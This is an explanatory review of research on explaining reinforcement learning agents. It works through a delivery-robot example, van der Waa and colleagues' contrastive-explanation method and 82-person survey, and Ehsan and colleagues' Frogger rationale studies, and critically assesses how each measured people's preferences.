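# What people prefer in explanations of reinforcement learning agents

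## What an explanation of a reinforcement learning agent can cover

Explainable reinforcement learning is artificial intelligence research into why a reinforcement learning agent behaves as it does. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, for instance in a game or when controlling a robot. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers in the field. An explanation can be a sentence about one move, a highlighted patch of the screen, or a decision tree that covers every situation the agent could meet. In a smaller group of studies, researchers show people two or more explanations of the same behaviour and ask which they prefer and why. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, surveyed 82 people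 and named four properties that might affect their preferences: how long the explanation is, how much information it contains, whether it concerns one action or the agent's general strategy, and whether the consequences it describes are near or distant.

### States, actions, rewards and the policy

A reinforcement learning agent acts in steps. At each step, it picks an action based on its state, which is the information it has about its situation. The environment then moves it to a new state and returns a reward, a number the designer uses to mark outcomes as good or bad. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, so π(s) is the action it takes in state s. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over the whole run of steps.

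Imagine a delivery robot in an office building. Its state includes its position and which nearby corridors have people in them. Its actions are to move forward, turn left, turn right or wait. It receives a reward of 1 when it hands over a parcel and nothing before that.

Most agents count later rewards for less than early ones. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return, the quantity the agent tries to maximise, as

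Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84. With γ at 0 the agent is completely myopic and cares only about the next reward.

Suppose the robot comes to a junction where the right-hand route to the customer takes 15 steps and the left-hand route 17. If nothing else mattered it would turn right. But there are people standing in the right-hand corridor, and one time in ten a robot that drives into a crowd gets stuck and never delivers. Turning right is then worth 0.9 × 0.86, or about 0.77, against 0.84 for turning left, and a well-trained robot turns left. (A risk of little more than 2 per cent would be enough to tip the balance.)

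Those two numbers could in principle answer a person who asks why the robot turned left, but they would not help much. An expected return of 0.84 could mean a guaranteed delivery in 17 steps or a 98 per cent chance of delivery in 15 steps. Ruggeri and Russo (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, criticise value functions in general for compressing everything that may happen later into one figure, which hides when it is likely to happen. Their method splits the figure into the outcome expected at each future step, up to a horizon that someone still has to choose.

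### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a classification

A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs makes one decision per photograph, and no decision affects the next. An explanation of a label only needs to cover features of the photograph and how the model works. Some of the same tools can also be used on agents. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Researchers have used them on agents that play Atari games, but each map covers only the current screen.

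Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid world to show what this leaves out. The agent must pick up a key, carry it to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares on the way are ice, where it risks a large penalty. A user asks why the agent has just moved right. One true answer is that it picked up the blue key earlier and so needs the blue lock. Another refers to the goal it has yet to reach. A third is that it puts speed above safety, so it accepts the ice. These causes lie in the past, in the future and in a trade-off between objectives, and whoever writes an explanation has to decide how much of this to include.

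Explanations of a reinforcement learning agent differ in how many states they cover. Many surveys distinguish local explanations, which concern a single choice in a single state, from global ones, which describe the agent's behaviour as a whole. "Action-level" and "policy-level" are more descriptive names for the same pair. Saulières adds an intermediate target, a particular stretch of interaction between the agent and its environment, such as one complete delivery.

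The other decision is how much of the future the explanation covers. In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) treat this as a separate axis. They call an explanation reactive if it covers only the immediate moment and proactive if it refers to longer-term consequences. The two decisions are distinct. In chess, for example, the reason for a single move may become clear only many moves later, so a good explanation of that move can be both action-level and long-term.

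### Six explanations of one left turn

The table below gives six explanations of the robot's turn at the junction. The first is a baseline, and each of the others changes one property of it while keeping the rest as similar as possible. "Facts" is the number of distinct pieces of information about why the robot takes the route it does.

| Version | Explanation | Words | Facts | Level | Scope | Contrastive |
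|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The robot turned left because that move leads into an empty corridor. | 12 | 1 | Action | Short-term | No |
| Wordy | The robot turned left at this junction because that move, the turn to the left, leads into a corridor that has nobody in it. | 24 | 1 | Action | Short-term | No |
| Detailed | The robot turned left because that leads into an empty, dry corridor. | 12 | 2 | Action | Short-term | No |
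| General | At junctions the robot takes whichever turn leads into an empty corridor. | 12 | 1 | Policy | Short-term | No |
| Far-sighted | The robot turned left because that move ends in a completed delivery. | 12 | 1 | Action | Long-term | No |
| Contrastive | The robot turned left, not right, because only left leads somewhere empty. | 12 | 2 | Action | Short-term | Yes |

The wordy version is twice as long as the plain one but adds no information, while the detailed version has an extra fact in the same number of words. Length and amount of information can therefore vary separately, although in ordinary writing more facts need more words.

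A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is what did not (the foil). Both terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton, and Miller (2017) brought them to the attention of researchers in this area in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. In Miller's example, a woman called Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would account for that just as well. A useful answer has to identify something that differs between the fact and the foil. According to *BXRL* (2026), the consequence for reinforcement learning is that the foil determines which causes count as explanatory. The left-hand corridor being empty explains why the robot turned left rather than right, but not why it turned left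 rather than waiting where it was, because the junction is empty too.

This is also why the contrastive version has two facts in the table: the left corridor is empty and the right one isn't. The fair comparison is with the detailed version, which also has two facts but no foil.

A foil can also be a whole policy rather than a single action. Van der Waa and colleagues let the fact be one action, several consecutive actions or an entire policy, and they build a foil policy from the user's question. They then simulate both policies and report the consequences that occur under the learned policy but not under the foil. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) contrasts only whole policies. Its contrastive explanation is a decision tree that gives the agent's action wherever it differs from that of a policy the reader already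 knows, and "same as contrast" everywhere else. For the robot, the explanation might be that it drives like the old model, except that it avoids crowded corridors. This is short, but only useful to a reader who remembers how the old model drove.

### Properties that travel together

Keeping the differences between the six versions separate took some contrivance, and they are rarely separate in explanations that people write for practical purposes. Krajna and colleagues illustrate their reactive and proactive types with two answers to why a self-driving car stopped. The reactive answer, in nine words, is that a pedestrian appeared in front of the car. The proactive answer takes 34 words and covers what would have happened if the car had driven on, how badly the pedestrian might have been hurt, and the aim of avoiding such an injury. It covers a longer term, but it is also nearly four times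 as long, contains several more facts, and has a foil (not stopping) that the reactive answer lacks. If people preferred it, nobody could tell from this pair alone which of the four differences was the reason. The three besides the longer term are confounds, meaning that each could account for a preference someone attributes to the longer term.

Making an explanation contrastive can shorten or lengthen it. Van der Waa and colleagues adopted contrastive explanations partly to limit information, because a full list of a policy's expected consequences soon becomes unwieldy. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports a computational test of that idea on a different kind of program, which acts on explicitly represented beliefs, desires and intentions. The contrastive explanations were significantly shorter than the full ones, and their median size stayed flat as the full explanations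 grew. In the robot table, however, adding a foil to the plain version also added a fact.

Level and information are the hardest pair to separate. The table counts one fact for the general version because it contains one rule, but a reader can apply that rule at every junction in the building. Whether this makes it more informative than the plain version depends on what one counts and on the reader. Krajna and colleagues observe that anyone who hears that a pedestrian stepped in front of a car infers the injury and the wish to avoid it from experience, so the short answer conveys as much as the long one. Someone who has never seen a delivery robot has less experience to draw on.

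### Preference, rating and prediction

Studies with human participants measure three different things, and a result about one of them is not automatically a result about the others.

The first is preference, meaning which explanation a person would rather have. The usual method is pairwise choice, in which a participant sees two explanations and picks the better one. Participants need a criterion for "better", so van der Waa and colleagues asked them to choose the explanation that most helped them understand the agent's behaviour, and then asked which properties had guided their choice.

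On a rating scale, participants use a fixed range of levels to rate how good, clear or easy each item seems, without having to choose between alternatives. Narayanan and colleagues, for instance, asked people after each question how difficult it had been, from 1 ("very easy") to 5 ("very hard"). Two explanations can receive the same rating even though most people would pick one over the other if they had to choose.

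Researchers can test whether an explanation has taught people anything about an agent by asking them to predict what it will do. In the basic version, which Gyevnar and Towers (2025) state formally in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, participants are given a state s and an explanation of the policy for that state, and try to name π(s), the action the agent will take. For the robot, the researcher would show a junction and ask which way it goes. An explanation that mentions the turn would give the answer away, so this test excludes some explanations that people might find useful. Gyevnar and Towers note that predicting single actions reveals little about behaviour that extends over hundreds of steps. They describe an alternative that favours explanations with a wider view, in which researchers train several agents on different rewards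 and ask participants which goal a given agent is pursuing. They also recommend including a condition with no explanation, to measure how well people do by guessing or by looking at the scene.

Gyevnar and Towers criticize studies that measure only preferences and ratings, because these reveal only people's opinions. This criticism seems right if an explanation is meant to help someone find a fault or work alongside the agent. They still want studies to collect opinions, though. An explanation that leaves people confident but wrong may be worse than none, and a study can detect this only if it records both confidence and errors.

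Researchers collecting these measures can assign explanations to participants in two basic ways. In a within-subject design, every participant sees every kind of explanation, and the researchers compare each person's responses to the different kinds. In a between-subject design, different groups see different kinds, and the researchers compare the groups' responses.

Narayanan and colleagues used the within-subject design. Each participant answered four questions with contrastive explanations and four with complete ones, which describe the policy without a foil. This removes much of the noise from some people being quicker or more careful than others. But what a participant learns from one explanation may carry over to the next, so no participant saw the same policy twice. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 70 people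 to two groups, 37 who received explanations of an agent's failures and 33 who did not. It set out to compare how accurately the groups identified the causes of failure and how satisfied they were with the agent's responses. Such a design can show that one group did better or gave higher ratings, but participants cannot choose between the alternatives because each has seen only one.

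## A survey of 82 people choosing between pairs of explanations

The 2018 paper by van der Waa and colleagues is mostly about how to generate explanations, and ends with the survey. The generation method affects how to interpret the survey results because it determines how action-level explanations differ from policy-level ones, and how contrastive explanations differ from full ones.

### The grid and the monster

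The agent in the study moves around a grid of squares. It starts in the bottom left and has to reach a goal in the top right, and at each step it can move up, down, left or right. The grid also contains a forest, several traps and a monster. The traps and the monster are all in one part of the grid, and as soon as the agent enters that part, the monster starts moving towards it. The run ends if the agent steps into a trap or onto a square next to the monster.

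The agent gets a small penalty for each step and a slightly larger one for a step into the forest. It gets a large penalty for entering a trap or a square next to the monster, and a large positive reward for reaching the goal. A route through the forest can therefore be worth taking if it avoids the monster. Each move has a small chance of a different result from the one intended, so walking close to a trap is risky even if the agent never chooses to step into it.

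The agent's state consists of its coordinates and whether a neighbouring square contains a forest, a trap or a monster. Training attaches values to these inputs, but they don't identify the monster as an opponent trying to stop the agent. If someone asked why the agent took a detour, the only answer available would be a list of coordinates and expected rewards.

Van der Waa and colleagues believed that non-experts in reinforcement learning mostly want to know what consequences the agent predicts and whether they are good or bad. An earlier method by Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah listed the conditions under which an agent takes each action. Van der Waa and colleagues thought that such a list describes what an agent does without explaining why, and that it becomes too long to follow in larger problems.

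### Translating states into concepts

Their method first translates the agent's states into terms a person would use. A set of classifiers, small programs that each output yes or no, detects conditions in the state such as "next to a trap", "next to a wall" or "in the forest". A second function takes these conditions and an action, and estimates the probability of each outcome in a fixed list. In the grid, the outcomes are being at the goal, in a trap, next to the monster or in the forest. The developer can mark each outcome as positive or negative, so that an explanation can present the two kinds differently.

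The agent never uses these concepts. It trains on the original states and rewards, and the classifiers can train alongside it, so the method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. But someone has to choose the concepts in advance, and an explanation can only be as accurate as the classifiers behind it. If the agent's route depended on its coordinates in a way that none of the concepts captured, the explanation could not include it.

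The method also needs a transition model, which predicts the state that follows a given action. In a simple grid, the rules of the task can serve as the model. Where nobody has written the rules down, the authors suggest training a separate model to learn them.

### Turning a question into a foil policy

In the paper's example, a user asks why the agent moves up and then right instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then up. Answering this properly requires some idea of what would have happened on the other route, so the method converts the user's alternative into a foil policy that it can simulate.

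It does this by adjusting the agent's action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. Q_t holds the values the agent has learned. Q_I holds extra value for the actions the user asked about, and is trained separately. The foil's values are the sum of the two:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Suppose moving up is worth 10 at the agent's current square and moving right is worth 8, so the learned policy moves up. If Q_I adds 3 to moving right, its total becomes 11 and the foil policy moves right. For the question above, Q_I adds the extra value to moving right on every square until a classifier detects a wall on the right, and to moving up from then on.

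Van der Waa and colleagues preferred to adjust the values rather than make the agent follow the user's instructions exactly, which would be simpler. With adjusted values, the agent can still depart from the suggested route when another action is valuable enough to outweigh the bonus. The simulation also uses the agent's normal way of selecting actions, so it better shows how this particular agent would behave if it favoured the user's route.

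Q_I comes from a reward that the method pays out for the requested action during simulation:

R_I(s, a_f) = (γ_f / γ) × w × [R(s, a_f) − R(s, a_t)] × (1 + ε)

a_f is the action the user asked about, and a_t is the one the agent learned. The bracket compares the rewards of the two actions. ε is a positive number that sets how strongly a_f should be preferred to a_t. The weight w decreases with distance from the current state, and γ_f is a discount factor for the foil, which can differ from the agent's γ.

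The printed formula doesn't quite match the paper's description. The bracket subtracts the learned action's reward from the requested action's, so the result is a penalty whenever the requested action is the worse of the two. Setting γ_f to 0 removes the adjustment entirely, although the paper says this setting forces the agent to do what the user suggested. It is clear enough from the text that the requested action should receive enough extra reward to make up the difference, plus a margin, and that this extra reward should fade with distance.

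### Changing how far the foil reaches

The fading follows a bell-shaped curve:

w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

where d is the distance between the agent's current state and the simulated one, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The authors don't report the value they used. With σ at 2, the weight is 1 at the current state, 0.37 at a distance of 2 and 0.02 at a distance of 4.

The table below continues the example. For simplicity, moving up is worth 10 and moving right is worth 8 on every square, and ε is 0.5. The full bonus is therefore 3, which is 1.5 times the gap of 2. The foil also uses only the bonus for the present step.

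| Distance | Weight | Bonus | Value of moving right | Value of moving up | The foil policy moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 10 | Right |
| 1 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 10 | Right |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 10 | Up |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 10 | Up |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 10 | Up |

The foil policy moves right twice and then returns to the agent's learned policy. With σ at 1, it would move right only once, so the comparison would be between two single actions. With σ at 6, it would move right four times. Raising ε also makes the foil move right more times, but less efficiently. With σ at 2, increasing ε from 0.5 to 2 adds one move to the right.

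The foil's discount factor controls how far ahead the foil policy takes into account opportunities to follow the user's suggestion. At 0, the policy takes the suggested action at every state close to the current one. Near 1, it may take a different action first if that creates more opportunities later. For instance, a foil policy that favours moving right might first go up a row because the row above has a longer clear stretch.

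The last setting is n, the number of steps to simulate. The paper recommends at least three times σ, since by that distance the weight is about 0.0001 and the foil policy is practically identical to the learned one. That means at least 6 steps when σ is 2 and at least 18 when σ is 6. The finished explanation describes what will happen over the next n actions, so explanations that compare longer stretches of behaviour will also describe more distant consequences, unless the researcher uses the same n throughout.

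### From two simulated paths to a sentence

The method simulates the learned policy and the foil policy from the same starting point. Because a move can have more than one result, the method either follows the most probable result at each step or calculates the probabilities of all the states the agent might reach. The first option gives a single path that is easy to describe, but it omits small risks. If each move had a 95 per cent chance of going as intended, a six-step path would go exactly as described only 74 per cent of the time. The explanation would leave out what happens in the other 26 per cent, which might include sliding into a trap.

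The classifiers then translate each step of the path into conditions and outcomes, and a template turns these into text. The basic template starts "For the next n actions I will mostly perform a", then lists the situations the agent will meet and the good and bad outcomes. Another template names two actions, gives the situations in which the agent takes each one, and lists the outcomes they prevent. The second template is closer to a description of a policy because it matches each action to situations.

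A contrastive explanation leaves out what the learned and foil routes share. Suppose the learned route passes a wall and the edge of a forest and reaches the goal, while the foil route passes the same wall, goes through the forest and ends next to the monster. A full explanation of the learned route would mention the wall, the edge of the forest and the goal, and a contrastive one would omit the wall. In set notation, the contrastive explanation is the relative complement, Path(π_t) \ Path(π_f).

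This keeps the explanation short, but it omits the monster, which appears only on the foil route. Someone who asks why the agent didn't go right would probably find the monster the most useful thing to know about. The authors describe a longer version that uses the symmetric difference, meaning everything that occurs on exactly one of the two routes. In the example, this would add the walk through the forest and the monster at the end of it.

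### What the participants saw and chose

In an online survey, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people example explanations of the agent's behaviour in the grid. The examples concerned either the next action or the whole policy. Some were contrastive, comparing the agent's choice with the second-best action or policy, while others listed all the consequences. The contrastive examples used the relative complement, the shorter of the two versions.

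The researchers also varied whether the agent's own choice served as the fact or the foil. If the formula stays the same when the two are swapped, the explanation lists the consequences that only the rejected alternative would have had. In the example above, the reader would then learn from one version that the agent's route leads to the goal, and from the other that the alternative leads to the monster.

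Participants saw the explanations in pairs and chose the one that helped them more to understand the agent's behaviour. Afterwards they reported which of the four properties had guided their choices: length, amount of information, whether the explanation described actions or strategies, or whether it described short-term or distant consequences.

The authors conclude that participants preferred explanations that address strategy and policy and that give ample information. They caution that the best action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so an explanation of a single action may have seemed trivial. The abstract and conclusion mention only the preference for policies over single actions, which suggests that they considered it the main result. They don't state whether participants preferred longer or shorter explanations, or whether they preferred explanations of short-term or distant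 consequences.

A plot shows the percentage of participants for each property, but the text gives no percentages, so readers can't tell from the text alone whether the preference for policy-level explanations was overwhelming or slight.

The explanations were made contrastive to limit the amount of information, but participants preferred ample information. People with that preference would presumably choose a full list of consequences instead, though van der Waa and colleagues don't report whether they did. In a later study of contrastive explanations, Narayanan and colleagues found that complete explanations were often preferred and never worse, at least when they were of a reasonable size, which is consistent with this expectation.

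### What the results leave out

The properties that the researchers varied and the properties that they asked about overlap only in part.

| Property | Varied in the examples | Offered as a reason | Preference stated in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action or policy | Yes | Yes | Policy |
| Contrastive or all consequences | Yes | No | None |
| Agent's choice as fact or foil | Yes | No | None |
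| Ample or little information | Indirectly, through the contrast | Yes | Ample |
| Long or short | Not stated | Yes | None |
| Short-term or distant consequences | Not stated | Yes | None |

Only the first property was both deliberately varied and available as a reason. Participants who consistently chose contrastive explanations because they were contrastive could not report this, except perhaps by picking "short" or "little information". They could give length, or whether consequences were short-term or distant, as a reason, but there is no description of how much the examples differed in either respect.

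The most important omission is how often participants chose each kind of explanation. Their main task was to pick one explanation from each pair, yet the paper reports only the reasons they gave afterwards. The researchers must have recorded how often people chose a policy-level explanation over an action-level one. That number would have measured the preference directly, without relying on people's ability to identify what had influenced them. A similar count for contrastive and full explanations would have filled in the second row of the table.

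The paper reports no significance test either, so readers must judge for themselves how much chance could have affected the results. If about half of the 82 participants gave a particular reason, the 95 per cent margin of error is about plus or minus 11 percentage points. If each participant had instead been asked whether strategies or actions appealed to them more, at least 51 of the 82 (62 per cent) would have had to choose strategies before a standard test could rule out an even split. With four properties to test, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is nearly one in five, if the four are independent.

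These calculations treat the participants as a random sample of some larger group, but the paper doesn't report their ages, how the researchers recruited them, or how much they knew about machine learning. Their knowledge could matter a great deal, because an engineer who has trained similar agents may want to know about a single odd move, while someone who has never seen such an agent may first need to learn how it generally behaves.

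The paper also omits the number of pairs, their order and the wording of the examples, which anyone repeating the survey would need. The authors say their method can generate both action-level and policy-level explanations, but they don't say that it generated the ones in the survey. If they wrote the examples by hand, the results apply only to the general form of the explanations, not to how well the method works in practice.

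Van der Waa and colleagues rightly call the survey a pilot. It is a reason to test whether people prefer policy-level explanations, ideally with a count of their choices and a task in which the best action is less obvious. It can't establish how strong that preference is or how common it is.

### Later work on evaluating explanations

The 2018 paper described plans for a more extensive user study of how well the explanations teach people about the agent, and how explanations relate to people's trust in its performance. No published study seems to match this description. In the doctoral thesis *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for human-AI collaboration* (2022), Van der Waa developed and evaluated explanations meant to help people work with AI agents.

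The closest later work, *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), tested explanations of advice on insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. The adviser was a fictitious program with a fixed set of rules rather than a reinforcement learning agent, and the participants, who did not have diabetes, imagined themselves as patients. The paper doesn't cite the 2018 survey, but it is relevant to interpreting the survey's results because the researchers measured both what people thought they understood and what they could actually do.

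One group of participants received rules, such as the temperature above which the program's advice would have been different. A second group received examples of similar past situations, and a third received no explanation. In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations with the program's advice. They then saw 30 new situations and had to predict the advice and pick out the factor that decided it.

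The rules helped people identify the deciding factor, but neither kind of explanation significantly improved their predictions. People given rules still rated their own understanding higher than people given no explanation. Across all participants, these ratings had practically no correlation with correct predictions (r = −0.007) and only a weak, non-significant correlation with identifying the right factor (r = 0.19). With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a true correlation of up to about 0.3, but a strong correlation looks unlikely.

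This is a problem for the 2018 survey, which asked participants to choose the explanation that *helped them most to understand* the agent but did not test whether it had helped. If perceived and actual understanding can differ, as they did in the insulin experiment, the survey's results are best read as a record of which explanations seemed helpful.

A second experiment, with 45 different people, showed that explanations can also do harm. The program's advice was now wrong in a third of cases, and participants had learned from feedback that it made mistakes. People who received explanations followed the advice more often than those who received none, even when it was wrong, and they did not make significantly more correct decisions.

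The 2018 survey falls short of several recommendations that Van der Waa and colleagues later made in their 2021 paper. They advised researchers to combine people's own reports with measures of their behaviour, and to avoid drawing participants' attention to the explanations being tested. They also preferred a controlled setting to an online one, where the quality of responses is often uncertain. The 2018 survey was online, asked people directly about the explanations and collected only their opinions. Even so, it went further than much of the field at the time. One review that the 2021 paper cites covered 62 articles on explainable agents and robots, and 41 per cent of them had not evaluated their explanations with users.

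Some participants in the insulin experiments made comments consistent with the preference for policy-level explanations. Most of those who received an explanation in the first experiment found it difficult to apply to new situations, and several wanted to know the reasoning behind a rule. Each explanation covered only a single decision, and the researchers thought the difficulty of applying it to others might be why the explanations had not helped more. They did not test a policy-level explanation, so the experiments could not show whether one would have worked better.

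## A comparison of narrow and broad explanations in the game Frogger

*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) compared two styles of explanation in the arcade game Frogger. One drew on the frog's immediate surroundings and the other on the whole board. Between 71 and 76 per cent of participants preferred the broader style, depending on the question. The 2018 survey also recorded people's choices between explanations but did not report them.

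Both styles explain one move at a time, so the study can't show whether people prefer policy-level explanations. It is relevant to how much an action-level explanation should include and how far into the future it should extend.

In Frogger, the player steers a frog from the bottom of the screen to the top. The frog has to dodge traffic on a road and then cross a river by jumping from log to log. It can move up, down, left or right.

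### Explaining a move as a player would

Ehsan and colleagues call their explanations rationales. A rationale justifies an action in a sentence or two, as a person might after doing the same thing. It doesn't have to describe how the agent reached its decision. The researchers accept this because non-experts find rationales easy to follow and a program can produce them in real time. They add that people who need a deeper or more technical account may also need another kind of explanation.

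In an earlier experiment, reported in *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) showed 53 people videos of three robots collecting food packages in a redrawn version of Frogger. The robots behaved identically, but one gave rationales, one only announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. Participants ranked the robot that gave rationales highest and the one that displayed numbers lowest, and the differences between all three were significant.

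An announcement such as "I will move right" gives no reason, so this ranking mainly shows that people like to hear a reason. Some participants found the rationales excessive, including one who preferred the announcements and complained that the other robot "talks too much". The 2019 study compared two styles that both give reasons, so it is a better test of how much explanation people want.

### Collecting reasons from 60 players

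To train a program to write rationales, Ehsan and colleagues needed examples of moves paired with reasons. They had 60 people play a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after every move while the player said aloud why they had made it. Speech-recognition software transcribed each answer, and the player could correct the text right away and again at the end of the game. The players produced more than 2,000 examples.

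The researchers then trained an encoder-decoder network, a type of neural network common in machine translation. The encoder condenses a sequence of symbols into a set of numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers into words. Here the symbols represented what was on each square, followed by the frog's position, latest move and remaining lives. Because the network learned from players' explanations of their own moves, its output is in effect a guess at what a player would have said after making the same move in the same situation.

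### A window and a whole board

The researchers produced the two styles by changing the network's input. In the focused view, the network received only a 7 by 7 window around the frog. They had found that a simple reinforcement learning agent could learn to play well with a window of this size, so the focused view gave the network the same information such an agent would use. They expected the network to write short rationales about the frog's immediate situation.

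In the complete view, the network received the entire board. The researchers added noise by giving each square a 20 per cent chance of being replaced with a dummy value. They did this to stop the network from relying on coincidental patterns and to give every part of the board an equal chance of influencing the text. They expected this version to produce more detailed rationales that looked further ahead.

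The paper gives a pair of rationales for each of the four directions. When the frog moved right, the focused-view rationale was that "I had cars to the left and in front of me" and needed to avoid them. The complete-view rationale was "to be more centered", which would leave "more time to react if a car comes from either side". Both rationales are 22 words long, but the first is about cars that are already there and the second is about cars that may come later.

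The other pairs are less evenly matched:

| Move | Reason in the focused view | Words | Reason in the complete view | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | There were cars to the left and in front | 22 | The centre leaves more time to react to cars | 22 |
| Up | The path ahead was clear | 17 | The truck would not hit the frog | 18 |
| Left | The frog could then jump onto the next log | 13 | Other logs would not arrive in time, and the frog would jump if its log drifted too far right | 37 |
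| Down | The frog would otherwise fall off | 12 | The middle log would not arrive in time, and three logs had to line up | 34 |

Explanations in the complete view average 28 words, and those in the focused view average 16. The difference comes mainly from the two moves among the logs in the river, where the complete view is nearly three times as long. On the road, the two styles are almost equal in length. The complete view also doesn't always include longer-term reasons, since its reason for moving up is as immediate as the focused view's.

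The longer rationales also contain mistakes, such as "law" for "log", which are probably speech-recognition errors that players didn't correct. The paper doesn't say whether these four pairs were among the ones that participants judged.

### Ratings next to human explanations

The first of the two studies tested whether the rationales were believable. Ehsan and colleagues divided 128 people into two groups of 64 and showed them five videos of single moves, two up and one each down, left and right. Three rationales accompanied each video. The network generated one, in the focused view for one group and the complete view for the other. Another was chosen at random from the players' explanations, and the third was the player's explanation that three researchers had unanimously picked as the best for that move.

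Participants rated every rationale on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", in response to four statements:

- **Confidence:** it made them confident in the character's ability to perform its task.
- **Human-likeness:** it looked as if a human had made it.
- **Adequate justification:** it adequately justified the action.
- **Understandability:** it helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

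Both styles scored significantly higher than the random explanations on all four measures. This is a low bar, as the authors acknowledge, because a random explanation is for some other move and may mention objects that aren't on the screen. The best human explanations scored significantly higher than either style.

The complete view also received higher ratings than the focused view, but a different group of people rated each one. *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, an earlier report of the same study by Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, warns that the comparison between the groups is suggestive and can't prove anything about the two styles. The 2019 paper omits this warning but notes that the study made no direct comparison.

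The ratings of the human explanations support the warning. Both groups should have rated these explanations similarly, since only the network's rationales differed between the groups. Yet the group that saw them next to the complete view rated them significantly lower. Ehsan and colleagues think participants rated the three rationales in each video relative to each other. If so, the ratings partly reflect how good the alternatives were, which makes them hard to compare across groups.

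### Five themes in the written answers

Participants also had to explain their ratings in their own words. The researchers labelled the reasons, grouped the labels and discussed the groups until they agreed on five themes. They then described which of the four ratings each theme seemed to influence.

| Theme | What it means | Ratings it influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual accuracy | Describes the relevant events correctly | Confidence, justification, understandability |
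| Intelligibility | Is coherent and mostly free of language errors | Confidence, human-likeness |
| Awareness | Shows a grasp of how the environment works | Confidence, justification |
| Relatability | Justifies the move in a way the reader can identify with | Human-likeness, understandability |
| Strategic detail | Shows foresight and planning | Confidence, human-likeness |

Some themes could raise or lower a rating depending on the participant. For instance, some people thought typing errors suggested a human author, while others thought a computer couldn't have written error-free explanations.

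Strategic detail, which the complete view was meant to add, influenced confidence and human-likeness but not understandability. Many participants said that understandability depended on whether a rationale fitted the situation, not on its length. The paper gives no count of the participants who mentioned this or any other theme.

The 2019 paper's example on length is also weaker than it first appears. One participant preferred a focused rationale to the best human one, and the researchers added in brackets that the human ones were typically longer. The earlier report prints a different version of the remark, which doesn't mention length. In that version, the participant objects to the reason itself, saying that the car in front of the frog didn't force it to move.

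### The direct comparison

For the second study, Ehsan and colleagues recruited 65 new participants, nearly all in the United States. The participants watched the same kind of videos, but each move came with both a focused and a complete rationale, labelled only as coming from System A and System B. They then described the most important difference between the systems and answered three questions about which they preferred.

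| Question | Focused view | Complete view | Share for complete view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which style gives more confidence in the agent's ability to do its task? | 15 | 48 | 76% |
| Which style should a companion robot use after a mistake? | 17 | 46 | 73% |
| Which style should it use after an action that is unexpected but not wrong? | 18 | 45 | 71% |

Each row adds up to 63, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other two participants. Even if both had preferred the focused view, the smallest majority for the complete view would still have been 69 per cent.

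Ehsan and colleagues report that all three preferences were significant, but they repeat the result for mistakes where the one for unexpected behaviour should be, which looks like a slip. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 18 would occur only about once in a thousand studies of this size. The size of the majority is less certain. Allowing for chance, a result of 71 per cent is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 59 to 81 per cent.

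A press release from Georgia Tech, the lead author's university, described the preference after mistakes and unexpected behaviour as a "3-to-1 margin". That fits the question about confidence, where the ratio was 3.2 to 1, but the ratios for the other two questions were 2.7 and 2.5 to 1.

None of the three questions was about which style helped people understand the agent, the criterion in the 2018 survey. A person might reasonably choose one style because it reassures them and another because it is clear, so the two results don't directly measure the same preference.

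### Why most people wanted the complete view, and some did not

Every participant mentioned detail and clarity when describing how the styles differed. Many connected this to planning. One thought the focused view covered "the raw mechanics of the very next move", while the complete view covered the entire picture. These comments matched the intended design, although the participants knew nothing about the window or the noise.

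People who found the complete view more trustworthy often said that it thought ahead. One said that knowing the agent's plan would let people catch mistakes before they happened. Another called the focused view's reasoning "a simple reactionary move".

When participants imagined a robot that had made a mistake, they wanted enough detail to find and repair the faulty step. Most would accept poor grammar in exchange. One found the complete view slightly harder to read but felt that "the details made up for it". When the robot's behaviour was surprising but not mistaken, participants still wanted to know how it perceived the situation so that they could follow its reasoning.

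Some people who preferred the focused view thought a mistake would be easier to find by "focusing on one step at a time". Others valued explanations that anyone could understand, whatever their education, and some associated brevity with confidence when the move was trivial.

These reasons suggest that a person's choice depends on what they intend to do with the explanation. Ehsan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, proposing that a companion robot could give short rationales in everyday use and switch to the complete view after a failure or a surprise.

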